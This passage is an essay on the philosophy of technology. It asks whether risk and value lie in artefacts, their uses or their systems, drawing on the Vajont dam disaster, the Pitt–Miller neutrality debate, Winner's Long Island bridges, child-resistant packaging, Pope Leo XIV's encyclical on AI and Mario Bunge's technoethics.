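# Where the risk of a technology lies: autonomous technology, neutral tools and the case of AI

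## What it means to say where a technology's risk lies

Philosophy of technology studies what technology is and how it affects human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* dates the field's beginnings to around 1500 and describes the early mood as hopeful. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627), for example, presented technology as a way to human flourishing. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) introduced doubt with its fictional country that bans machines for fear that they will develop into a race able to replace humankind. Most twentieth-century philosophers who wrote about technology were critical of it, including Jacques Ellul, a French scholar trained in law, and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

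Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of technology is about what or whom to blame for harm. When a power station or a drug injures people, some observers blame the thing itself, others blame the people who used it, and others blame the companies, ministries and markets that directed its development. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence (AI) and give much the same answers. These answers are hard to compare because "technology" can refer to several things, and a risk can "lie" somewhere in several senses.

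### What "technology" refers to

A technology such as the car involves knowledge, an artefact, its uses and a system of organisations, and each of these can go wrong while the others are in order. The knowledge is what engineers know about making engines and brakes, and it would survive if every car were scrapped. The artefact is the car itself. Driving it to work or into a crowd is a use. The system includes manufacturers, road builders, insurers and licensing offices.

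Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, similarly sorts the philosophical literature by whether writers take technology to mean artefacts, systems, a form of knowledge, or a whole technological outlook on reality. He does not list use separately, though many people place the fault there. He also suggests that the camps disagree partly because they study different things. People who regard technology as a neutral instrument tend to study single artefacts, which a user picks up and directs, while those who regard it as a power over society tend to study large systems, in which people are components and no one in particular seems to be in control.

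### What "lies" can mean

Someone who says "the risk lies in the brakes" may mean that the brakes are among the causes of the harm, or that changing them is the easiest way to prevent it. The speaker may also be blaming whoever made the brakes. Causing harm is not enough for blame, because people are to blame only for what they knew or should have known and could have done something about. Or the speaker may be making a legal claim about who must answer in court or pay.

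The cause of an accident, the person to blame for it, the means of preventing it and the party liable for it can all be different. A small child who runs into the road is a cause of the accident but is not to blame for it. A speed bump might have prevented the accident, although few people would call the lack of one the main cause. The driver's employer may have to pay damages despite having done nothing wrong.

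### The Vajont dam, 1963

In 1957 SADE, the regional electricity monopoly, began building the Vajont dam across a gorge in north-eastern Italy. On the evening of 9 October 1963, some 270 million cubic metres of rock slid off Monte Toc into the reservoir in less than 45 seconds. The wave cleared the top of the dam by more than 100 metres, fell into the valley and destroyed most of the town of Longarone and several villages. Almost 2,000 people died. Parco Dolomiti Friulane's *Visitors Center of Erto and Casso (PN)* gives 1,909 victims, the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs 1,910, and L'Indipendente's *Strage del Vajont* (2024) 1,918.

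The Vaiont dam survived the 1963 landslide with only minor damage, according to *The 1963 Vaiont Landslide* (Genevois and Ghirotti, 2005), which cites a later estimate that the dam had withstood eight times its design load.

There had been warnings for four years. In March 1959, when the dam was well advanced, a landslide fell into the nearby Pontesei reservoir and sent water over the dam there. SADE asked the consultant Leopold Müller to study the slopes at Vajont, and in 1960 two geologists on his programme, Edoardo Semenza and Giudici, reported signs of an enormous prehistoric landslide on Monte Toc. Semenza believed the old mass could move again as the lake filled, but other consultants did not accept this. That October a fissure about two kilometres long opened across the mountainside, and on 4 November about 700,000 cubic metres of rock fell into the lake.

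According to *The Vajont Landslide* (Genevois and Tecca, 2013), Müller estimated the moving mass at 200 million cubic metres in February 1961 and thought it impossible to stabilise. SADE lowered the lake, dug a bypass tunnel to control the water in case of a great slide, and commissioned tests on a hydraulic model from its own research centre. The modellers assumed two successive slides of 20 to 40 million cubic metres, and based on their results, a water level of 700 metres above sea level was taken to be safe. The lake was at about that level when a single slide came down, with more than three times the combined volume of the two largest slides they had modelled.

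The state was involved throughout. The High Council of Public Works approved the design in 1957 but asked for further geological surveys. A state commission inspected the works, and in April 1961 two of its members, Penta and Francesco Sensidoni, reported no sign of a deep landslide and no immediate danger. SADE later got permission to refill the lake in stages. A local newspaper that warned of landslides near the site faced legal action for spreading false news, according to the case study *Vajont Dam (Italy, 1963)*.

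How much the artefact contributed depends on whether it includes the reservoir as well as the dam. The dam was sound, but SADE had also created a reservoir, and IUGS Geoheritage's *Vajont landslide* identifies the groundwater changes from filling it as the most important trigger, though geologists still debate the mechanics. A reservoir against that slope was dangerous however good its dam. The operator chose the site and went on filling the reservoir, and the authorities approved the plans and let the filling continue. The limited knowledge of the time also contributed. As Genevois and Ghirotti point out, dam projects did not then usually include a study of the slopes around the reservoir, and the experts who expected a very large slide thought it would be slow and that they could control it by raising and lowering the water.

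The easiest way to prevent the deaths changed over time. Before 1957 it was to build somewhere else, and in 1961 and 1962 it was to keep the lake low. By October 1963 lowering the water was no longer a dependable remedy. The engineers were already doing it, and the slope still sped up to 20 centimetres a day before it gave way. Moving people out would still have worked. On the night of 7 October an order went out to evacuate the Monte Toc area, while the people of Longarone, below the dam, stayed in their homes.

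The official findings on blame conflicted. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 1965 that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. According to Lotto (2019), the public prosecutor wrote in November 1967 that company engineers and ministry officials bore grave responsibility for an event that had been foreseeable since 1960. The evidence favours the prosecutor on the size of the slide, since Müller's figure was not far off. The experts had a better excuse for not foreseeing its speed, but that hardly justifies their conduct in the last week, when a mass of roughly known size was accelerating above a lake and a town lay below the lake.

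At first instance, the criminal court convicted three defendants only of failing to raise the alarm, according to Parco Dolomiti Friulane. In March 1971 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, went further. It found that there had been a negligent disaster, aggravated because the defendants had foreseen the event, according to L'Amico del Popolo (2023). The ruling left two men convicted, whom L'Indipendente names as Alberico Biadene, the company's head of the dam, and Sensidoni, chief engineer of the state dams service. In 2000 a civil court ordered the state electricity company ENEL to pay about 6.1 million euros in damages in a case brought by local municipalities. ENEL had taken over the plant only after SADE built it, and had no part in choosing the site.

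### Why shares of a risk may not add up

It is tempting to ask what percentage of such a disaster came from the design and what percentage from the operation. Often there is no such percentage. Suppose that harm needs both a flawed design and careless operation, that a flawed design has probability 0.1 and careless operation 0.2, and that the two are independent. Then

P(harm) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

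Either correcting the design or making the operation careful would be enough to reduce the probability of an accident from 0.02 to zero. Each factor therefore accounts for the whole 0.02, and the two "shares" add up to 200 per cent. A designer who says that careful operators would have prevented every accident is right, and so are operators who say that a better design would have done so.

If either fault alone is enough to cause harm, the two reductions add up to less than the total risk. The probability of harm is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. A sound design lowers it by 0.08 and careful operation by 0.18, a total of 0.26. The remaining 0.02 is the probability that both faults are present, in which case fixing only one does not prevent the harm.

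The assumption of independence is also questionable. In the case where harm needs both faults, suppose that the commercial pressure behind a flawed design also leads to careless operation, so that carelessness has probability 0.6 whenever the design is flawed. The probability of harm is now 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, three times what it was. This can happen even if flawed designs and careless operation are each no more common overall than before, because the two faults are now more likely to occur together. At Vajont, one company designed the dam, ran the filling, hired the consultants and owned the centre that modelled the wave. An organisation can add to a risk by making faults more likely to coincide, even if it introduces no new fault.

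A court can still divide damages between a designer and an operator, equally if it chooses. That is a decision about who pays, and the way the causes combined to produce the harm does not determine each party's share.

### Neutral or value-laden, controlled or autonomous

Disagreements over particular disasters reflect more general views of technology. Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, sorts these views by two questions. The first is whether technology is neutral, as money seems to be because it can serve any way of life, or value-laden, like a religion, which commits its followers to a particular one. The second is whether people control how technology develops. Feenberg calls technology autonomous if people still do the inventing but do not decide what the next step will be.

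| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Determinism (Marx, post-war modernisation theorists) | Instrumentalism (the common modern view) |
| **Value-laden** | Substantivism (Ellul, Heidegger) | Critical theory (Feenberg himself) |

Instrumentalism holds that technology is a means under human control and that we should judge it by the ends it serves. Marx and the modernisation theorists agreed that technology was neutral and served basic human needs, but thought that societies had to adapt to it. Substantivists think that adopting modern technology means adopting a way of life devoted to efficiency and power, and that people can do little to redirect it. Feenberg thinks that artefacts embody different values depending on their design, and that democratic institutions could choose among designs.

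Ellul fits his place in the table fairly well. Feenberg's *From Essentialism to Constructivism* quotes Ellul's claim that technique "has become autonomous", though technique for Ellul covers every method that people choose for its efficiency, and machines are only one part of it. Heidegger fits badly, although Feenberg calls him the most famous substantivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Heidegger, technology's grip on modern society is a symptom of a mistaken attitude towards Being that has been growing for almost 25 centuries. His subject is enframing, the way in which everything comes to appear as stock for use, and neither axis of the table measures that.

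The philosopher Mario Bunge, whom the lecture leaves out, is hard to classify for another reason. He separates science, technology and the goals they serve, and holds the technologist responsible, which puts him among those who think people are in control. Whether he counts as thinking technology is neutral is less clear, because the answer may differ for a piece of knowledge and for the project in which engineers apply it.

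The Vajont trial shows how these categories overlap in practice. *Il mito della tecnica neutra e progressiva. La prova del Vajont* (Ferrara, 2017) reprints parts of a speech that Sandro Canestrini, a lawyer for the victims, gave in court in September 1969. The heading above the excerpts calls neutral technique a myth. Canestrini told the judges that this was also a trial of technology, but he mostly described engineers serving a monopoly. One example was Carlo Semenza, who had advised his son to tone down some statements so that plans for the dam would win approval. Someone who believes tools are neutral could accept nearly all of this and say that the wrong people had controlled the technology.

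### Three claims that need separate names

The grid also combines two claims that are better defined separately. Feenberg's determinist believes both that technological advance drives history and that people do not control that advance. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, but the grid has no box for that position.

The neutrality thesis is the claim that only the uses of artefacts are good or bad, not the artefacts themselves. The autonomy thesis is the claim that technology as a whole develops by its own logic and that human choices do not in practice steer it. This is separate from whether a single machine can act without step-by-step instructions. Technological determinism is the claim that technology is the main cause of social change. Bruce Bimber has argued for a much stricter definition, on which past technology and the laws of nature allow only one possible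 future for society, but Swer objects that hardly anyone has ever held such a view.

Each of the three theses can be true while the other two are false. Only the neutrality thesis would be true if tools carried no values, people decided which tools to develop, and religion and war caused the great changes in society. Only the autonomy thesis would be true if inventions had values built into them and followed a course that nobody could alter, but religion and war changed society most. Only determinism would be true if a parliament freely chose a railway network whose design favoured some towns over others, and the railways then changed the country more than anything else did.

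Authors combine them in most of the possible ways. Feenberg counts most substantivists as determinists, and Swer notes that many determinists agree with their instrumentalist opponents that technology is value-neutral.

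## Are technologies neutral tools?

The best-known version of the neutrality thesis is a slogan of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby: "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Those who repeat it can accept that guns are dangerous and that people use them for bad ends, but they judge the shooting and the shooter to be bad, not the gun.

Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis that technologies are neutral tools. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Boaz Miller (2021) writes that the thesis is still common among the public and people who develop technology. He thinks this may be partly because critics had never properly answered its most thorough defender, the philosopher Joseph Pitt.

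### Pitt's argument

Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, defines a value as a kind of endorsement in which a person or group prefers some state of affairs and is moved to act on that preference. A town that values road safety wants fewer accidents and spends money to prevent them. A bridge has no preferences, so if Pitt is right about what values are, they belong to people, and an object can only be a product of those values.

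In *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, which includes Pitt's chapter, the editors Kroes and Verbeek point out that traditional ethics goes further by assessing only agents and their acts. On this view, a gun is not even morally neutral, because it is not the kind of thing that could be morally good, bad or in between.

Pitt then challenges anyone who disagrees to find the value in the object. He imagines the drawing of a road bridge whose designer supposedly kept it low for racist reasons, and asks which mark on the paper is the racism. The clearance and the depth of the roadbed are both numbers, and he sees no principled way to call one a human value and the other engineering. At the bridge itself he sees bricks and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

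The same object can also serve opposite ends. A knife can kill an innocent person or peel an orange for a starving one. Pitt's own example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech. The university's president may see prestige in it, the players may see a step towards a professional career, and the students may see everything good about the place. Pitt asks whose values the stadium contains, if it contains any.

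His last point, a moral one, is that people who blame objects excuse themselves. "Machines don't make you do anything," he writes, and someone who chooses to use a machine for a crime cannot blame the machine.

Pitt claims that artefacts contain no values, but in his conclusion he says that he has more seriously defended a weaker claim, that even if artefacts did contain values, there would be so many that saying so would tell us nothing. Here he draws on Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists cannot decide how much evidence is enough without deciding how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that engineers can cast a concrete ceiling by a cheaper new method. How sure they must be that it is safe depends on how they weigh safety against cost. Designers, managers, manufacturers and marketing staff all make decisions like this. If such decisions make artefacts value-laden, then everything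 people do is value-laden in the same way, and calling an artefact value-laden does not distinguish a torture rack from a garden gate.

Miller answers the challenge to find the value by arguing that a value could be present without being easy to see. He compares values in artefacts to the worth of a five-dollar bill. The bill is worth five dollars because people treat it as money, but that is still a fact about the bill, and someone who thinks it worthless is wrong. Pitt could reply that the comparison supports his own view, since the bill's worth comes entirely from people. But the same is true of much else we ordinarily say about artefacts. A piece of steel is a bottle opener only because people make and use such things to open bottles, which weighing the steel would not reveal.

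Miller also objects to Pitt's definition of a value. A person can value excellence in archery, he says, without wanting to practise or watch it. He prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. This definition stops Pitt from ruling out values in objects by definition alone, but it does not show that an object can have a value, since Pitt could say that people do the ranking.

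The point about excuses does not help either side much. As Miller notes, belief in neutrality can excuse people too. Arms companies say they merely supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as a man concerned only with technical matters. He later wrote that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks. Besides, the fact that a belief gives people an excuse is not evidence that it is false.

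### Winner's bridges and reactors

The low bridge in Pitt's example comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), an essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. The essay describes about two hundred overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who built many of New York's public works between the 1920s and the 1970s, had them made low on purpose. Buses could not pass under them, so poor and Black New Yorkers, who often had no car, could not easily reach the beaches.

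*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces the story from Winner back to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on two conversations. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses and who said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and found it was eleven feet high. Joerges knew of no earlier source for Moses's intention.

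Joerges also offers a more ordinary explanation. American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, because planners thought of them as long, thin parks for pleasure driving. The only exception he mentions is the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where the bus companies won access after a long argument. Higher bridges on Long Island would have cost a good deal more, and buses would still have been excluded. People could also get to the beaches by other roads. Joerges does not clear Moses of prejudice, and he reports that Moses blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach. But he doubts that the bridges did what Winner says they did.

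This seriously weakens the most famous example in the field. The conceptual point still holds, because a planner clearly *could* use a low bridge to keep people out, and philosophers on both sides often treat the story as true for the sake of argument. But much of the argument's force comes from a real injustice, so the argument is weaker if that injustice worked mainly through other means.

Suppose that Winner is right about the motive and Joerges about the rule. The low bridges and the rule were then each enough to stop the buses, so removing only one would have made no difference. But a legislature can repeal a rule in an afternoon, while raising two hundred bridges would take years and a great deal of money.

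Miller uses this durability to answer the charge that talk of values in artefacts is trivial. The New York subway has many staircases, narrow platforms and few lifts. Its builders could have made it accessible to people with disabilities from the start. To make it accessible now, engineers would have to dig up much of it and move water pipes and electrical cables. The people who made the original choice are dead, but wheelchair users still live with it. Pitt could reply that constitutions also outlast their authors, and that a long-lasting effect is still only an effect. That is fair, but Miller gives a good reason to pay special attention to choices built into physical structures, even if all human choices involve values.

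Winner also argues that some technologies need a particular political arrangement, or at least suit one much better than others, regardless of anyone's hidden motives. As Joerges summarises him, Winner separates what a technology strictly requires from what it only favours, and conditions within its operation from those in the society around it. Nuclear energy is his example of a strict requirement within a technology's operation. A reactor needs trained staff with clear lines of command. Its used fuel contains plutonium, which thieves might make into a bomb, so someone must guard the material, vet the people who handle it and keep some of the details secret.

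Joerges takes Winner to mean that a country cannot choose nuclear plants and still keep democratic forms of society. This is too strong as a claim about whole countries, since France and Sweden have run reactors for decades under elected governments. It is more plausible as a claim about what happens inside the plants. Pitt could accept that narrower claim and still say that the need for guards is a fact about plutonium and thieves, while people decide whether the electricity is worth it. But that need limits the comparison with a knife. Someone can buy a knife without accepting the harm people do with knives, whereas a country that builds a reactor has to accept the guards, however good its reasons for wanting the power.

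### Values that designers put into things

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, give the most careful account of what it would mean for an artefact to embody a value. They start by separating two questions that people often confuse. One is whether a thing is valuable for its own sake (final value) or only as a means to something else (instrumental value). The other is whether its value depends only on its own properties or also on its relations to other things and people. A mother's wedding ring can be worth keeping for its own sake even though its value comes from having belonged to her.

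Nearly everyone agrees that tools are useful, so instrumental value is not what the dispute is about. Nor would it be fair to ask for a value that an artefact has regardless of its relation to people. Without people it would be a lump of matter and have no function at all. What Kroes and van de Poel look for is a final value that depends partly on the relation between the artefact and those who made it. On their account, an artefact *x* embodies such a value *G* if:

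1. in suitable circumstances, the properties that designers gave *x* can achieve *G* or contribute to it;
2. the designers designed *x* for *G*; and
3. *x* has this capacity because they designed it for *G*.

They claim only that these conditions are sufficient, and leave open whether they are also necessary.

A sea dike meets the conditions. Its function is to keep the land behind it from flooding, which is hard to tell apart from keeping the people there safe, and engineers set the requirements for dikes with that safety in mind. An ordinary knife does not meet them, because its function is just to cut, even though cutting bread may help to keep someone alive. Similarly, a museum may use a hygrometer, which measures humidity, to protect its paintings, but that use does not make protecting paintings part of a hygrometer's function.

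A technology can also embody a value that is not part of its function. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, but it can embody safety if its designers also made accidents unlikely. Kroes and van de Poel say that Moses's bridges can embody a disvalue, racism, in the same way if Winner's version is true. The bridges' function was to carry one road over another, and in Winner's version, shutting people out was a side effect that Moses wanted.

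Kroes and van de Poel distinguish the value that designers intend, the value that an artefact embodies and the value that is realised when people use it. Designers may fail to embody the value they intend. Someone who set out to build a pacemaker but produced a device more likely to kill than to save would not have embodied the value of life in it. Even when an artefact embodies a value, its use may not realise that value. A speed bump embodies road safety, but it does nothing for safety on a racing circuit, where drivers take it fast to show their skill.

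Pitt's best reply uses the second condition against them. If two engineers built identical low bridges, one to keep Black people away from a beach and the other to save concrete, only the first bridge would embody racism on this account, although the same buses would be unable to pass under either. Pitt could say that the whole difference is in the engineers.

Kroes and van de Poel can answer that functions work in the same way. Two identical pieces of metal may be a doorstop and a paperweight because their makers had different purposes. If makers' purposes can give an object a function, it is hard to see why they cannot give it a value. This seems to be a good answer, and Pitt would need a further reason to treat values differently. But if a bridge's embodied value depends on its makers' purposes, it is no guide to how many people the bridge keeps from the beach, which would be better measured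 directly.

In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2020), Michael Klenk objects that, on accounts of this kind, people cannot tell which values an artefact embodies, and those values cannot change. His alternative starts from what an artefact makes people more likely to do in given circumstances, which is easier to observe and can change with the circumstances. It can also account for unintended effects. Miller mentions a 2009 video in which an HP camera follows a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Presumably nobody designed it to do that, so the case would not meet the conditions above, although the man has good reason to complain about the camera.

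Miller also proposes a test for whether an artefact embodies a value. He says it may be said to do so if it performs a function that is itself value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else could reasonably justify those features. This gives Pitt some of the evidence he asks for, since an investigator can examine the features and ask what else could explain them. If Joerges is right, the bridges would probably fail the test, because the bus ban and the cost of raising them are reasonable explanations of their height. Bars that divide a park bench into single seats are a harder case. Miller thinks they are there to stop homeless people from sleeping on the bench, but they could also be justified as armrests for people with weak knees.

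The furnaces of the Nazi death camps easily pass this test, because only mass killing explains their combination of features. Miller relies on work by Eric Katz, who showed that they differed from ordinary cremation furnaces. They had extra chambers so that the operators could burn bodies faster, and they mixed the ashes of different people, since no family would be collecting them.

A defender of neutrality can agree that the furnaces are overwhelming evidence of what their makers wanted, just as a written order would be. Miller replies that the question also affects what engineers should do. If the furnaces are neutral, he argues, engineers asked to build such things must weigh the possible good uses against the bad, whereas if they are evil in themselves, nobody should build them even in an emergency. But Pitt does not have to accept this. The claim that an object has no moral value of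 its own does not imply that it has a fair share of good uses, or that deciding whether to build it is just a matter of adding them up, so someone can think a furnace is merely metal and brick and still think it unforgivable to build one for murderers.

### When a technology changes what options cost

David Morrow argued in 2014 that technologies can lead good people to do bad things. He takes neutrality to be the claim that a new technology has bad effects on balance only if its users have condemnable preferences, such as a wish to hurt others. He uses simple economics to argue against this claim. A new technology changes what people stand to gain or lose from their actions. If it makes refusing to cooperate more rewarding, everyone may end up worse off, even though nobody wanted that.

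To see how, suppose that ten households live around a lake. An extra day's fishing brings a household 5 units of income, but it also depletes the stock, which costs each of the ten households 1 unit, including the one that goes out. With oars, the trip also costs 6 units of effort. The household's net gain is

5 − 1 − 6 = −2,

so everyone stays at home. Then outboard motors arrive and reduce the effort to 1 unit. The gain from going out is now

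5 − 1 − 1 = 3,

and this holds whatever the neighbours do, so all ten households go. Each of them now bears the cost of ten trips and ends up with

5 − 10 − 1 = −6.

Nobody in this example is cruel or unusually greedy. The households want the same things as before, and only how easily they can act on those wants has changed. Morrow adds that people tend to undervalue future benefits, so a technology can also do harm by making a short-sighted choice easier.

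Pitt could accept all this, since the households decided to go out and could agree on a limit. The motor could also take a sick child to a doctor, so it would be odd to call it bad. But people often conclude from neutrality that when a technology has done harm, some user must have been wicked or careless, and Morrow's argument counts against that. It also gives a reason to examine an invention before anyone has misused it, because a change in incentives can be foreseeable even when no particular user's behaviour is.

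### Medicine bottles that small children cannot open

In the early 1970s the United States began to require child-resistant packaging for aspirin and oral prescription medicines, typically a cap that adults could open and small children could not. The case is useful because the packaging changed while small children were no more sensible about pills than before.

Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, estimated how much the packaging had reduced deaths among American children under five from accidentally swallowing these drugs. He analysed annual death rates from 1964 to 1992 using a regression, which separates the influence of several factors. After allowing for changes in prescription drug use and the general improvement in child safety, he estimated that the packaging had reduced deaths by about 1.4 a year per million children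 from 1974 onwards. That came to about 460 fewer deaths over 19 years, and a death rate as much as 45 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, a safety alert from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, gives an estimate of about 700 lives saved when aspirin is included.

This was a natural experiment, not a controlled trial. The rule applied to the whole country, so no comparable group of American families kept getting the old bottles. Some parents may also have become more careful as they heard more about poisoning, while others may have trusted the cap and left the bottle within reach. A regression can allow for a steady trend towards safer homes, but it cannot rule out everything else that changed at about the same time. Even so, the estimated reduction is large, and it is clear how a cap that a child cannot open would produce it.

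Adults could still defeat the packaging. *Accidental ingestions of oral prescription drugs* (Jacobson, Rock and colleagues, 1989) surveyed 1,866 incidents reported to nine poison control centres in spring 1986. Toxic drugs were more often out of their usual place, and more often in an ordinary container or none at all. When a child swallowed a toxic drug at home, it belonged to someone outside the immediate family in 35 per cent of cases, most often a grandparent. A report from the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) describes incidents in which the cap itself had not failed. In 18 per cent of cases someone had not closed it properly, and in 25 per cent the medicine was in a different container from the original.

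The fall in deaths does not refute the neutrality thesis, because it cannot show whether the value is in the cap or only in the people who required it. Pitt never denied that objects have effects. He can say that legislators valued children's lives and required a cap that would protect them, and that it did. Kroes and van de Poel can say that the cap embodies safety, since designers made it for safety and it works because they did. The death rates fit both descriptions. If manufacturers had begun to use stiffer caps only because they were cheaper, the same number of children might have lived, but the cap would not have met the conditions for embodying safety.

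Changing an object can prevent harm even when people are to blame for it. A parent who leaves pills on a kitchen table may well be at fault, but changing the bottle saved hundreds of children without first making parents more careful. This evidence refutes a practical conclusion that often comes with the gun slogan, that if people are to blame, we should change people rather than objects. Someone who believes that only people can be good or bad therefore has just as much reason as anyone else to regulate objects, including AI models.

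### The two claims in *Magnifica Humanitas*

The question of neutrality came up again in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's letter on artificial intelligence and his first encyclical, a formal letter of teaching. He signed it on 15 May and the Vatican released it on 25 May, according to a news report also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* (Brockhaus, 2026).

Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026, para. 9) denies that technology is "inherently evil" but says that it is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Pitt could accept most of this reason, even though the conclusion seems to contradict him directly, since all four groups are human beings and the technology gets its character from them. Pitt would only add that with so many people involved it is hard to say whose character it has taken on. An instrumentalist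 could agree that a surveillance system built for a police state will probably suit a police state, and conclude that we should be careful about who builds such systems. Bunge, who holds technologists responsible for the goals they serve, could say much the same.

Paragraph 92 goes further and says that technology is "not simply a tool", which an instrumentalist has to deny. Judging a tool by the ends it serves requires ends that do not come from the tool. If using a technology changes what people want and what they count as success, it has helped to set the standard by which they judge it. Pope Francis had already made this argument in his encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015). He called the habit of treating everything as material to master and manipulate the "technocratic paradigm", and said that technological products create a framework that shapes how people live. On his view, people who think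 they are merely using technology may already have adopted this paradigm.

There is some evidence that tools can change what their owners want. Miller quotes Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx and compared it to becoming a superhero. Canada knew that if he kept carrying it, he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Perhaps the gun brought out wishes Canada already had, or perhaps the neighbourhood made the difference. Two memories are not enough to decide between these explanations, but Canada's is hard to reconcile with the idea that a gun only serves intentions its owner already had.

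Technologies can also change standards. In the early years of the modern Olympics, judges decided sprint races by eye. Miller points out that photo-finish cameras, once available, soon became a requirement for deciding who had won. An instrumentalist can say that the goal, a fair result, never changed and that the camera only served it better. That is plausible for a sprint, but less so when the goal is vague, such as a good education, and people come to define it by whatever their instruments can measure.

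Pope Leo does not conclude that people have lost control. Tony Lopez's *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence* quotes him as calling for moral discernment so that human intelligence "guides technical innovations" and decides on their limits. A summary on a Vatican website describes the right choice as putting human dignity at the centre and "reducing technical progress to an instrument". This is close to the instrumental view, but it makes being an instrument a goal, which implies that technical progress is not simply an instrument now. Leo therefore rejects neutrality without accepting the autonomy thesis. Ellul rejects neutrality and accepts the autonomy thesis, because he denies that anyone can separate a technique from the way people use it.

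## Bunge: science, technology and the responsibility of the technologist

Mario Bunge (1919–2020), an Argentine physicist who taught philosophy at McGill University, also rejected neutrality without accepting the autonomy thesis. Unlike many critics of neutrality, he admired technology and wanted more of it, provided that it served the public. But he thought that some technology is evil and that the people who design it should be held responsible for it. His view is often summarised as the claim that technology is innocent and only its applications can be bad, which is close to what he believed about pure science.

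### How a law becomes a rule

Bunge distinguished science from technology in a 1966 paper, *Technology as Applied Science*. Scientists try to find out what the world is like, and technologists use their findings and the same general method to change it. According to Cupani (2004), in *A tecnologia como problema filosófico*, Bunge later defined technology as a field of knowledge for designing artefacts and planning how to make, run and maintain them using scientific knowledge. He called practical skill without this scientific basis "technique", a much narrower use of the word than Ellul's. On this definition, an engineer who designs brakes is doing technology, but a driver who presses the pedal is not.

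Bunge counts a diverted river, a sports team and a patient's cure as artefacts, as well as machines. *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies* (Bunge, 1999) lists management, law and artificial intelligence among the technologies, alongside mining and genetic engineering.

Technologists use two kinds of theory. Substantive theories are about the things people act on. The theory of flight, for example, applies fluid dynamics to aircraft. Operative theories are about the action itself, such as how best to distribute air traffic over a region. They start from the practical problem and may combine mathematics with pilots' know-how. In either case, a technologist will often accept a shallower theory than a scientist would, one that relates a system's inputs to its outputs and ignores the mechanism in between.

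Cupani gives a simple example of how a scientific law supports a practical rule:

1. The law is that water boils at 100°C.
2. A second statement brings in something a person can do: if someone heats water to 100°C, it boils.
3. Two rules follow. To boil water, heat it to 100°C. To stop it from boiling, keep it below 100°C.

The law is true or false, whereas the rules are effective or ineffective. The law also supports both rules equally well, so a cook cannot use it to decide which to follow. In his 1999 paper Bunge makes the same point with a supposed law that the crime rate depends on the unemployment rate. Under this law, a government that wants less crime should create jobs, and one that wants more crime should ignore unemployment. He accuses the businesses that build and run jails of relying on the second rule. Such a simple law is doubtful, but the example illustrates Bunge's view that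 good and evil come in when someone chooses a goal.

A common objection to Bunge is that technology is not just applied science, because practical inventions have often come before the science that explains them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. Bunge can reply that Newcomen practised technique rather than technology, but that makes his thesis true largely by definition. The Wright brothers are a harder case for him because they used a scientific method but had no finished science to apply. When their gliders produced less lift than they expected from published figures, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and measured many wing shapes themselves.

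Bunge's view accommodates the Wrights better than the title of his paper suggests, because he says that technologists develop theories of their own. He regards design as creative work, so he does not share the belief, described in *A Formal Theory of Technology?*, that technology is merely a lower level of knowledge because it is applied science. If anything, the objection makes designers more responsible. Engineers choose what to aim for and what to assume, as SADE's modellers did when they assumed two smaller slides at Vajont, so they cannot claim that a law of nature dictated their designs.

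### Is pure science always good?

In *Towards a Technoethics* (1975), Bunge argues that all pure science is good or at worst indifferent, because by definition it aims only to improve our models of the world, and knowledge is good in itself. The journal *The Monist* published a version of the paper in 1977.

Bunge's argument depends heavily on his definition of pure science. Doing science also involves actions, such as publishing a result, that can have foreseeable consequences. Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish measurements that bore on a nuclear chain reaction, because he feared that Germany would use them. Those measurements were pure science by Bunge's definition, but it was still reasonable to ask whether publishing them was right.

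Bunge was still defending scientists more than thirty years later. In Drago's interview *Mario Bunge* (2009), he said that military engineers design weapons and that only one or two dozen of the great American scientists he knew of had done so. He guessed that perhaps one scientific paper in ten thousand reaches technology, and that only a small fraction of those reach the arms industry. Even if he is right about the proportion, it is a poor measure of the harm, since a few papers on fission mattered more to the arms industry than thousands of others.

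In the 1975 paper, Bunge names scientists, engineers and managers as the people most responsible for the state of the world, and complains that most of them disclaim responsibility for the suffering around them. He can therefore hold that a piece of knowledge is innocent without excusing the person who discovered it.

### "Inherently evil" technology

Some of Bunge's claims about technology in the 1975 paper seem to contradict each other. He first says that there is "nothing inherently wrong with science, engineering, or managing", although there can be much evil in their goals and side effects. Two pages later he describes the technology of killing as "inherently evil", and includes in it planning aggression and designing weapons, defoliants and extermination camps. Then he calls technology in general "morally ambivalent" and concludes that it can be valuable, worthless or evil depending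 on the ends it serves.

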